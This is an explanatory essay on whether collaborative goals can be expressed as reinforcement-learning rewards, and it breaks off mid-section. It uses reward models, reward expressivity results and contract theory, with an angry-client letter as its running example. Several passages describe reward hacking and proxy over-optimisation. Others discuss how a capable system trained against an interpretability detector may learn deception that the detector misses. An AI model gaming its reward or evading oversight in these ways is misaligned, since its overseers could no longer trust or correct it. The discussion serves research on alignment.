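# Reward optimisation and human-AI collaboration: can collaborative goals be written as rewards?

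## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems by trial and error. Developers score what a system does with a number, called the reward, and adjust the system so that its later behaviour scores higher. The method produced programs that play Atari games and Go, and AI companies now use it to shape the assistants that draft letters, write code and answer questions. Working with such an assistant is a form of human-AI collaboration, in which a person and a system work together towards something the person wants. Researchers disagree about how well reinforcement learning suits this collaboration. Some argue that good collaborators depend on a great deal that neither of them states, and that a reward leaves this out. Others answer that a reward can represent any goal, or that a system can learn the right reward from people's judgements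 even when nobody can write it down.

Suppose a client writes to a firm, angry that a delivery came three weeks late. The manager forwards the message to an AI assistant and asks for a reply to sign. The reply should not promise a refund, since only the finance department can grant one, or blame the colleague who mishandled the order. It should also sound like the manager, who has been writing to this client for six years. The manager mentions none of these requirements. A long-serving deputy would meet them all without asking, but a temp on their first morning might not meet any.

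### Rewards that people write and rewards that systems learn

In reinforcement learning, a system receives an observation at each step, picks an action and receives a reward. The policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a trained network. For the letter, the observation is the client's message and the manager's request, the action is a draft, and the policy assigns a probability to every draft the system could write. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ over everything that might happen, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a point today counts for more than a point next week.

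The search works by trying different drafts and comparing their scores. Suppose the system writes two drafts for the same message, and they score 2 and 1. Training compares each score with the average, 1.5, and adjusts the network to make the first draft, and drafts like it, more probable and the second less probable. Over many thousands of messages, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, and a draft gains probability just as fast if it scores well for a bad reason.

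It therefore matters where the number comes from. An explicit reward is one that people wrote down as a rule or formula, such as a game score or a passed test. Games come with one, but ordinary work does not. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that this is true even of tasks as simple as answering email. The firm in the example could still try writing a rule that subtracts a point from any draft containing the word "refund". But that rule would penalise "I'm afraid we can't offer a refund", which the manager would happily sign, and let through "we will return your money in full". Better rules exist, but whoever writes them has to foresee each such case.

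A learned reward is an estimate from evidence of what people want, and the commonest evidence is a comparison. Developers show a person two drafts, A and B, and record which one the person prefers. They then train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a message and a draft and puts out a score, r. To connect scores with choices they assume that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person will prefer one draft to the other:

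P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and exp is the exponential function. If the two drafts have equal scores, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. Suppose instead that draft A, which apologises and offers a phone call, scores 2, and draft B, which promises a refund, scores 1. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, they would choose A about 95 times in 100.

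Fitting works in reverse, estimating scores from people's choices. Each time a person chooses A over B, training raises r(A) and lowers r(B) in proportion to how far the predicted probability of that choice fell short of 1. The change is much larger if the model had given A a 27 per cent chance than if it had given A a 95 per cent chance. If people choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, the increases and decreases cancel out when r(A) − r(B) equals the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost 1.

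This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores rank the drafts but don't show whether any draft is good enough to send. A comparison also records which draft was chosen, but not why. A manager who rejects draft B may have disliked the refund, the tone or the length, and separating these reasons takes many comparisons in which the three features vary independently.

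Once the reward model fits the comparisons, developers train the policy to maximise the average learned score. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) writes this score as r̂(x, y), where x is the input and y is the output. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Both approaches are called preference training.

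### What partners leave unsaid

Tacit understanding is grasping a partner's meaning, standards or expectations that the partner has not stated. People leave these unstated for different reasons, and the reason affects whether an AI system could discover them.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions, that is, what partners know and also take each other to know. Two pianists playing a duet must already share an idea of which piece they are playing, and they must keep adjusting to each other's entrances, tempo and loudness. A man who complains about "my dogs" relies on his listener to work out that he means his feet.

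Clark and Brennan mainly studied how people add to this stock, a process they call grounding. In a conversation they analyse, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had uttered the question but had not succeeded in asking it until Barbara understood him. Partners continue grounding until both believe that the listener has understood well enough "for current purposes", and they try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker will often offer a rough or incomplete phrase and let the listener help repair it, because that takes less joint effort than composing a perfect one.

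The ban on refunds is an example. The manager could state it in three words but leaves it out because everyone at the firm knows who grants refunds. An assistant that didn't know this could find out by asking.

Other things go unsaid because the partners have no chance to settle them. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. The couple have not agreed on a meeting place, so each has to go where the other will expect, knowing that the other is reasoning in the same way. They will probably meet if the store has a spot so obvious that each is sure the other has thought of it too. Such a spot is a focal point.

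Schelling tried the idea on an informal sample of people. He offered partners a prize if both named the same side of a coin, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. The prize was the same for either side, but two people picked at random from a population like that would match about three times in four, compared with one time in two if they chose blindly. In another version, heads paid one player $3 and the partner $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of the 22 players who stood to earn less from heads, 15 still chose it.

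Focal points depend on who the partners are. When Schelling asked where to meet a stranger in New York City, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. His respondents included many Yale students in the 1950s. Schelling told Steelman in a 2005 interview, *Thomas Schelling*, that men and women at New England colleges mostly studied separately then, that couples met in New York, and that the trains all ran to Grand Central. Students asked in later years almost never gave that answer.

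A solution that people keep using can become a convention, one of several equally workable ways of doing something, which works because both partners expect it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts agree that conventions are "up to us", since neither human nature nor the rest of the world dictates them. The philosopher David Lewis, whose *Convention* (1969) gave the best-known analysis, considered a telephone call that cuts out. If both people redial at once, or both wait, they stay disconnected. In Oberlin, when Lewis was young, the original caller rang back. The opposite rule would have worked just as well if everyone had followed it.

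The manager's style is harder to pass on than a refund policy or a rule about telephones. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps upright without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. We also recognise faces without being able to describe fully how they look. British police at the time built likenesses from a file of 550 features, and Polanyi observed that any description of a person will usually fit millions of others, though we could tell that person from all of them at a glance.

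On Polanyi's account, teaching does not remove the difficulty. An instructor can name some of the movements in a skill, and motion studies can identify more, but the pupil still has to discover how to put them together, which the teacher could not say. "Sound like me" is a request of this kind. The manager could probably pick out one of their own letters from a pile of twenty, but would struggle to list the features that distinguished it. Polanyi noted that witnesses sometimes pick a man out at an identification parade after failing to recognise his photograph. Comparison data likewise record choices that people can make without explaining them.

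Real requests mix these. "Do not blame my colleague" looks like common ground, because the whole office takes that loyalty for granted and could easily put it into words. But "the order was entered incorrectly" names nobody and could still implicate the colleague if the client knows who enters the orders. Whether that wording counts as blame is a matter of judgement, and the manager might recognise that a draft goes too far only on reading it.

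### Four claims

The complaint that rewards miss what collaborators leave unsaid can mean any of these:

1. No reward expresses the goal.
2. A reward for the goal exists, but nobody can write it.
3. Everyone knows the reward, but it does not settle which of a partner's conventions to follow.
4. Optimising a stand-in for the goal damages what it stands for.

People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another, so it helps to know what each claim would mean for the letter and what would count against it.

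According to claim 1, no assignment of numbers to drafts, or to whole correspondences, would rank them as the manager would. This could be because the manager has no consistent ranking. For example, the manager might prefer a warm draft to a brisk one, the brisk one to a formal one, and the formal one to the warm one. No scores can match these preferences, because the warm draft would have to score higher than itself. It could also be because the manager declines to weigh loyalty to the colleague against frankness with the client.

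Rewards also differ in what they may depend on. A Markov reward depends only on the present situation and action, while a history-based reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the firm promised last week to ring the client on Friday, a good letter today has to be consistent with that promise. A history-based reward can take the promise into account, but a reward computed only from today's message cannot. A goal that no Markov reward can express may therefore still have a history-based one. This distinction is central to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). To refute claim 1 for the letter, someone would have to produce a reward that ranks the possibilities as the manager does, or prove that one must exist. An assistant's bad behaviour is not evidence either way, because its developers may have used the wrong reward.

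Claim 2 grants that the right scores exist. The manager ranks drafts consistently, and "sounds like me" goes into the ranking, but no one can turn it into a rule. Leike and colleagues start from this problem when they describe users as having only an "implicit understanding" of what they want done. A written rule would refute the claim if it matched the manager's choices on letters the rule's author had never seen, and still matched them after a system had trained on it. An accurate reward model would not refute the claim, because nobody wrote the network's millions of internal numbers as a description of the manager's style. Its success would show that people can do without a written rule. Critics can also overreach by treating something unstated as something that nobody can state. The refund ban, for example, went unstated but is easy to state.

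To illustrate claim 3, we can ignore style and give everyone the same score: 1 if the client receives exactly one reply, 0 if the client receives none or two. In some offices the assistant sends the letter once it is ready, and in others the assistant leaves it in a folder for the manager to send. Both routines earn 1. But if the assistant waits while the manager assumes the letter has gone, the client gets no reply, and if both send it, the client gets two. The score is complete and correct, but it gives the assistant no reason to pick one routine over the other, just as the prize in Schelling's coin example was the same for heads as for tails.

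The assistant here needs information about this manager, whether from watching, from asking or from knowing how such offices usually work. More data about outcomes would not help. The reward could include a term for following the manager's routine, but then it would no longer be something everyone knows, because that term depends on a habit the assistant has yet to discover. A system would be evidence against claim 3 if it trained on the shared score alone, with no information about people's habits, and then worked with strangers as smoothly as those strangers work with each other. Claim 3 does not apply to tasks with a single best way of doing things.

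Claim 4 concerns proxy rewards, which stand in for what people want because developers cannot measure it. Suppose the firm trains its assistant on the ratings that clients give to replies. At first this would probably help. Among ten drafts, the one a client rates highest may well be the clearest and most courteous, and the manager would have chosen it too. But among ten thousand drafts, some will promise refunds or name the colleague at fault, and an angry client may rate those highest. The harder the system searches for high ratings, the more likely it is to find a draft that pleases the client but harms the firm. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy reward so far that what it stood for gets worse.

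Using the manager's own approval as the score would not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that people may prefer, in the moment, something that harms the joint work later, for example by leading them to rely on the system too much. A manager who likes confident, finished-looking drafts may stop checking them. A plainer example is BLEU, a standard score for machine translation accuracy, which Leike and colleagues cite as a poor proxy that yields degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. It would count against claim 4 if developers kept optimising a proxy and the thing it stood for, measured separately, kept improving. Whether this happens may well depend on the proxy and on how strongly it is optimised.

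Suppose the assistant trained on client ratings starts giving away refunds, and a critic concludes that no score can capture collaboration. The refunds support claim 4 but not claim 1, because a better score might have prevented them. Claims 1 and 2 cannot both be true of the same goal, since claim 2 assumes that a suitable reward exists and claim 1 rules that out. But claim 2 often leads to claim 4, because people who cannot write down what they want tend to use something they can count instead.

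### The two sides

Critics make different claims. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), who devised a measure of tacit understanding between people and AI systems, argue in *TUX* that task success and explicit rewards capture "only a limited form of collaboration". They are thinking of a partner who hears "this does not fit my style" and has to work out what the style is. Chen and colleagues want developers to optimise whole interactions rather than single outputs. They object to rewards that ignore the history of the work, but they still propose a reward, one that depends on that history. Other objections come from within reinforcement learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the belief that reward maximisation can represent every goal among the dogmas that have shaped their field.

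That belief is the reward hypothesis, which comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", as Bowling and colleagues quote it, amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. The hypothesis directly contradicts claim 1, but leaves open whether anyone can write the number down for a particular goal. Part of its appeal comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, which Sutton repeated in a conversation that AIhub published in 2021. If every goal amounts to maximising reward, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then a complete solution to reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

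In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". This proposal concerns where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis concerns what goals are. On that view, the ability to read a colleague's silence would be one more that helps an agent pursue reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Scalar reward is not enough*, whose title disputes the reliance on a single number.

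Leike and colleagues defend reward on more practical grounds. They accept that users often cannot specify what they want, and propose that systems learn the reward from users' feedback and then optimise it. Part of their argument is that most people learn what others intend even though the concepts involved are fuzzy, and that machine learning has done well with fuzzy concepts when it has enough examples. They describe their proposal as a direction for research and say that success is not guaranteed.

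## Can every collaborative goal be expressed as a reward in principle?

To test claim 1, that no reward expresses the goal, we need to define "express". Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward to a sentence. The numbers are the reward's form, and its meaning is the ranking of behaviour they produce when added up. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward keeps the meaning the same because the ranking doesn't change.

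In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this question with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob will learn from whatever reward she gives him. She might think of her task as a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the sequences of events that policies lead to. If she has a list, a reward expresses the task when every acceptable policy earns a higher expected total reward than every other policy. A stricter version also requires all acceptable policies to earn the same expected total.

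A goal is easy to express as a reward if only one deterministic policy is acceptable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. The reward can be 1 for the action that policy would take and 0 for any other. They consider this test too weak because training on a complicated problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Collaboration adds another difficulty because partners often accept several ways of doing a job but not a mixture of them.

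### Two documents, one spelling

One of Abel and colleagues' examples is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid. The agent may choose left, right, up or down, but it must never turn. A Markov reward depends on the agent's position and its current move, and neither shows whether the agent has just turned. In a second example, the agent faces two situations with the same two actions and must use each action in exactly one situation. Abel and colleagues call this task XOR-like, after the logical operation "one or the other but not both".

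The same problem arises in office work. Suppose the manager asks the assistant for a letter to the client and a summary for the file. Either British or American spelling will do, but the two documents must match. Let b₁ and a₁ be the scores for a British and an American letter, and b₂ and a₂ the scores for a British and an American summary. The four possible totals are:

| Letter | Summary | Total | Acceptable? |
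|---|---|---|---|
| British | British | b₁ + b₂ | yes |
| American | American | a₁ + a₂ | yes |
| British | American | b₁ + a₂ | no |
| American | British | a₁ + b₂ | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to b₁ + b₂ + a₁ + a₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable total were larger than each unacceptable total, the acceptable totals would have a larger sum. The sums are equal, so no choice of four numbers works. For example, giving a point for each British document gives the British pair 2, the mixed pairs 1 and the American pair 0. Discounting does not help either, because it shrinks b₂ and a₂ by the same factor.

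The summary's score could instead depend on the letter. The letter earns nothing, and the summary earns 1 if its spelling matches the letter's and 0 otherwise. Both matching pairs then total 1 and both mixed pairs total 0, as the manager wanted. This reward is history-based. Engineers can get the same effect by adding the spelling used so far to the description of the present situation, which makes the reward Markov again. Abel and colleagues ruled this out by treating that description as fixed, but they used this method in a follow-up paper to repair the XOR-like example.

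For spelling, the note is one word long, but other goals need more memory. Twenty choices between two options produce over a million possible histories, and this rapid growth makes Abel and colleagues doubt that unrestricted history-based rewards are reasonable to learn.

Someone also has to know which facts about the past to keep. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that the choice depends on the goal. If a person only wants to reach the park, all routes there are equivalent. If the person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café become a separate category. By the same reasoning, an engineer who adds "spelling so far" to the situation can write the reward, but has put part of what the manager wants into the description of the world instead of the reward.

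A reward must also depend on history when partners differ in patience. Suppose the manager halves the value of a benefit for every week of delay, while a colleague reduces it by only a tenth. A plan that weights the two equally today gives the colleague's benefits about nineteen times the weight of the manager's in week five. But a reward that depends only on the present situation will return to equal weights in week five, so the plan will change. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general conclusion in its title.

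Tasks that no Markov reward can express are easy to find. Abel and colleagues built small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the lists could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share of such lists grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the lists were random and not drawn from what people ask of collaborators, the experiment cannot show how common the problem is at work.

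The test runs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a power of the problem's size, not exponentially. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the individual rewards, and the weights reflect how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. The example with two documents gives four inequalities, which cannot all be satisfied. The method needs a full model of the environment and a full list of acceptable policies, and nobody has either for letters to clients.

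The result matters for preference training too. A reward model can score consistency if it takes both documents as input, but not if it takes only the summary, however many comparisons people supply. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ranks 17 ways of specifying objectives by what they can express and notes that many methods for learning rewards assume the Markov form.

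### From consistent preferences to a reward

Whether a history-based reward can rescue every goal depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories and, because outcomes are uncertain, over gambles between histories. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, laid down for rational preference:

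- Completeness: of any two gambles, the manager prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if the manager prefers A to B, the manager also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

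Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, u, whose expected value ranks all the gambles correctly. A reward follows almost at once. Write h for everything that has happened so far, t for the next step, and h·t for the history with that step added. The reward for the step is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

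When we add these rewards over a whole correspondence, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the final history minus the utility of the empty one. Maximising expected reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. If a matching pair of documents has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, the formula gives 0 for the letter, then 1 for the summary if it matches the letter and 0 if it doesn't. This is the repair described above.

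Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds "trivially" in this form. They also warn that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward, since it can depend on every detail of the history, which in the manager's case could mean six years of letters. The formula proves that a reward exists but doesn't help anyone write it, because it takes u as given, and anyone able to use it would already know how good every possible correspondence was.

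If preferences can range over whole histories, any behaviour maximises some reward, so we learn almost nothing about what a collaborator will do from knowing that such a reward exists. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, in a circle. These choices look intransitive, but they make sense if the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. Similarly, a manager whose preferences among warm, brisk and formal drafts seem circular may just dislike sending a client two letters in a row in the same tone.

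For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about timing. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on the step. An opening step can therefore shrink the difference between two continuations, even to nothing, but cannot reverse it. Matching spelling requires a reversal, because a British summary is better after a British letter and worse after an American one. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and they supply a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

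A goal that violates only the timing axiom can't be expressed as a Markov reward, but it can still be expressed as a reward that depends on the history. A critic who wants to defend claim 1 in full needs a goal that violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, or one that is not about histories.

### Values that nobody has ranked

Completeness seems open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. The manager might likewise be unable to compare a frank draft, which tells the client exactly what went wrong, with a loyal one, which protects the colleague.

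Having no ranking is different from being indifferent. If the manager were indifferent between the frank and loyal drafts, a small improvement to the frank one, such as a better closing line, would make it the preferred draft. If the manager has not decided how to weigh frankness against loyalty, the same improvement would still leave the drafts unranked. Numerical scores cannot represent this, because equal scores would place the improved frank draft above the loyal one, and unequal scores would already rank one of the original drafts above the other.

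Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to support the objection. Evolution fills different niches with organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that cannot be ranked on a single scale. They conclude that the underlying goal of living things, to persist and replicate, has no complete ordering and so cannot be expressed as a reward. This is weak evidence about collaboration, because the manager has to choose one letter to send, while nobody has to choose between grass and grasshoppers.

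One reply is that a reward need not reproduce the gaps in a person's preferences. Abel and colleagues allow Alice's ranking to be partial and require only that the reward agree with the comparisons she does make. A score that puts the improved frank draft above the original meets this requirement wherever it places the loyal draft. However, a system trained on that score will settle the conflict between frankness and loyalty without the manager knowing there was one. If the manager would rather see both drafts in such cases, showing both is also an action, so a reward can score it above sending either. The objection fully holds only if the manager also cannot rank seeing both drafts against letting the system choose.

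### Minimum standards

Many instructions set a minimum rather than ask for as much of something as possible. Hamidi and Deacon concede that the reward hypothesis is compatible with having several aims, because a fixed formula can combine them into one number. But they object that some aims are limits to respect, as when an animal gathers food while keeping its risk at a level it can survive.

Suppose the manager wants to save as much time as possible, provided that on average no more than 5 per cent of letters contain a promise the firm can't keep. The assistant can draft quickly or carefully, or leave the manager to write by hand:

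| Method | Minutes saved per letter | Letters with a bad promise |
|---|---|---|
| Quick drafts | 10 | 8% |
| Careful drafts | 4 | 4% |
| By hand | 0 | 0% |

The manager prefers careful drafts to quick ones, since quick drafts break the limit. Suppose the manager will write half the letters by hand, chosen by coin toss, whichever drafts are used for the rest. Averaged over all the letters, quick drafts now save 5 minutes with 4 per cent bad promises, and careful drafts save 2 minutes with 2 per cent. Both are within the limit, so the manager now prefers the quick ones. Mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case, and a second one that violates continuity.

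A penalty for each bad promise does not solve the problem. The manager's best plan is to use quick drafts for five letters in eight, picked at random, and to write the rest by hand. This saves 6.25 minutes a letter and reaches the limit exactly. The mixture can maximise a score only if both methods score the same, which requires a penalty of 125 minutes per bad promise. Using quick drafts for every letter then scores equally well, although it breaks the limit. With a higher penalty, writing every letter by hand scores best, and with a lower one, using quick drafts for every letter does. As Hamidi and Deacon point out, such a limit may require a randomised policy, whereas a single reward always has a best policy that is not random.

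Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a goal involving several rewards can be expressed as one Markov reward, with the same ranking of policies, only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. Thresholds fail this condition except in degenerate cases, and so do goals that depend on whichever reward is lowest and goals that put one reward strictly ahead of another. Letting the reward depend on history doesn't make the manager's limit expressible either, because the limit applies to an average over everything that might happen, and no single history contains that average.

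Bowling and colleagues answer that limits of this kind do not always fit their notion of a goal. That is consistent, but it will not satisfy a manager who has just set such a limit. The manager probably meant something like "no more than 50 bad promises in this year's thousand letters", which is a fact about one history. The utility of a year can then be the minutes saved if the count stays at 50 or below, and zero if it goes over. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, so a history-based reward exists. A floor on each letter works in the same way, with a large penalty for breaking it. Only a manager who refused any chance of a bad promise, whatever the benefit, would still violate continuity, and that manager could hardly send any letters.

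If the manager does mean an average, developers can keep the rewards separate. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that maximise one reward while keeping another above a threshold, and others that follow a strict order of priority. Abel and Ho list constrained and strictly prioritised goals among the "goal languages" that can express more than Markov rewards. A minimum standard is therefore evidence against relying on a single numerical reward, but not against using numerical rewards in training.

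### Options left open, and reasons for acting

Some requests are about what could happen rather than what does happen. A user who says "Don't leave me unable to change the letter" wants to keep the option of changing it, whether or not they use it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example of requiring an agent to always be able to return to where it started. They prove that an ordinary reward can express any modal task in one known environment, but that no single reward can express such a task in every environment unless the task doesn't actually depend on what could happen.

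In the firm's present email system, developers could list the situations in which the manager can still withdraw a letter, and penalise the assistant for leaving those situations. The same list would be wrong in a new system that sends messages immediately. Skalse and Abate consider such lists laborious and contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let a system learn in environments that nobody has mapped. They sketch a training method in which the reward also depends on how the environment works. The goal can therefore be expressed, but only with information that a standard reward leaves out.

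The manager may also care why the assistant acts as it does. Suppose two assistants both keep the colleague's name out of every letter. One considers the harm that naming would do to the colleague, and the other considers only the chance that the manager will reject the draft. If their letters are identical in all circumstances, any reward that depends only on the letters must give both the same total. Bowling and colleagues' framework rules out a preference between them, because it assumes that preferences between policies follow from the histories those policies produce. The manager's goal falls outside the framework because histories of observations and actions leave out the assistant's reasons, not because an axiom fails.

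Much of the worry about motives is about behaviour that nobody has seen yet. The second assistant might name the colleague in a message that the manager will never read. The two assistants would score differently if the reward covered unread messages, but people can only score what they find out about. In Byrnes's view, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for being caught lying, and a capable enough system will learn to avoid being caught. Byrnes applies this to all rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its results, and calls them "behaviorist".

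Byrnes's remedy, modelled on people, is a reward that also depends on the system's internal states. On Byrnes's account of the brain, someone who believes that a distant friend is suffering feels bad at once, even if nobody is watching and they have witnessed nothing. Pride works similarly, because imagining a friend's approval is pleasant even when the friend is absent. If the brain's reward can respond to beliefs and thoughts, a designed reward might too, using interpretability tools, which estimate what a network is representing from its internal activity.

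In a well-known objection, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes accepts this for straightforward training of language models, but offers a narrower defence in a 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Byrnes argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Reward changes desires, while the detector reads beliefs, so training does not directly push beliefs into a form the detector would miss.

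In a correction added a week later, Byrnes conceded that if a plan to deceive without setting off the detector arises by chance, the reward will still reinforce it. The design is also for a kind of AI that nobody has built, and Byrnes claims only that the idea is not obviously doomed. Even so, if a motive is a fact about a system's internal state, a reward can in principle depend on it. The open question is whether any detector stays accurate once a system trains against it.

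### How much of claim 1 survives

Claim 1 is a theorem for Markov rewards, and ordinary requests such as matching two documents are enough to prove it. For rewards in general, it holds only in narrower cases: a conflict of values that the manager can neither settle nor rank as something to ask about, a limit on an average that the manager would not restate as a limit on actual results, or a motive that leaves no readable trace inside the system. The angry client's letter need not involve any of these. A history-based reward can include the ban on refunds, the loyalty to the colleague and the promise to ring on Friday. It can also include the manager's style if the manager's preferences among drafts are consistent.

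## Can people write down what they want from a collaborator?

According to Claim 2, a suitable reward exists for the angry client's letter, but nobody can write that reward down. People have a similar problem when they work for each other. A contract sets out what one party should do for another, but it leaves a lot out, and economists and lawyers have studied why for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a legal scholar, applies that research to rewards.

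### Contracts with gaps

A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance, much as a perfect reward would score every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract that only looks complete, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The parties would not expect delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

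Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody thought of the case. Others arise because the parties decided that drafting a term would cost more than it was worth. Parties also leave out terms, such as "write tactfully", that no court could enforce because nobody could verify a breach or describe one unambiguously. Finally, they may leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a court decide.

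Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that each of these reasons has a counterpart in reward design. Designers overlook cases, or stop adding them when the engineering becomes too expensive. They may have a goal that no known technique can turn into a working reward, much as a contract writer may have a term that no court can verify. They also release a first version and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should treat the problem as fundamental rather than as poor engineering. A good engineer can close any gap that someone has noticed, but the causes of gaps will remain in the next situation.

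Their main example, adapted from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but later a vase stands on the robot's route. The robot earns the same reward for a delivered box whether or not the vase breaks, so if going around the vase takes even slightly longer, the highest-scoring route goes straight through it.

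A person hired on the same terms, with pay for each box and no mention of vases, would walk round the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the contract's implied terms, which come from law, custom and shared norms. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Both parties can risk such a short contract because they know in advance that these norms will fill the gaps.

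The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but whether the robot should avoid breaking one depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is sacred, those patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that AI systems learn to predict what a community would condemn, and treat the predicted condemnation as a penalty.

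They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme. It would help more with some of the manager's expectations than with others. Most office workers know not to blame a colleague in front of a client, but no general norm covers how this manager has written to this client for six years. The comparison with contracts also shows only that nobody can write everything down in advance, so it might still be possible to write down any particular expectation.

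One response is to treat the written reward as incomplete. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers have particular training situations in mind, and that a system will later encounter others, such as new kinds of terrain. They treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations.

### Mistaking a means for an end

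People can also mistakenly write down a means to their goal as if it were the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

To show how much damage this confusion can do, they built an example with three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and waits for a chance to move on, which comes with probability ε at each step. It then reaches the means state, which costs 1 point. From there it can go to the end state, which earns M points and leads back to the common state, or stay and lose another point every step.

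Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full round takes about 100 steps of waiting, one step at the means and one at the end. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 points in about 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. An agent that stays at the means gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Suppose the designer notices that every success passes through the means and gives it 5 points instead of −1, to encourage the agent. A full round now earns 105 points in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step:

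| Policy | What the designer wants, per step | Reward as written, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete each round | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

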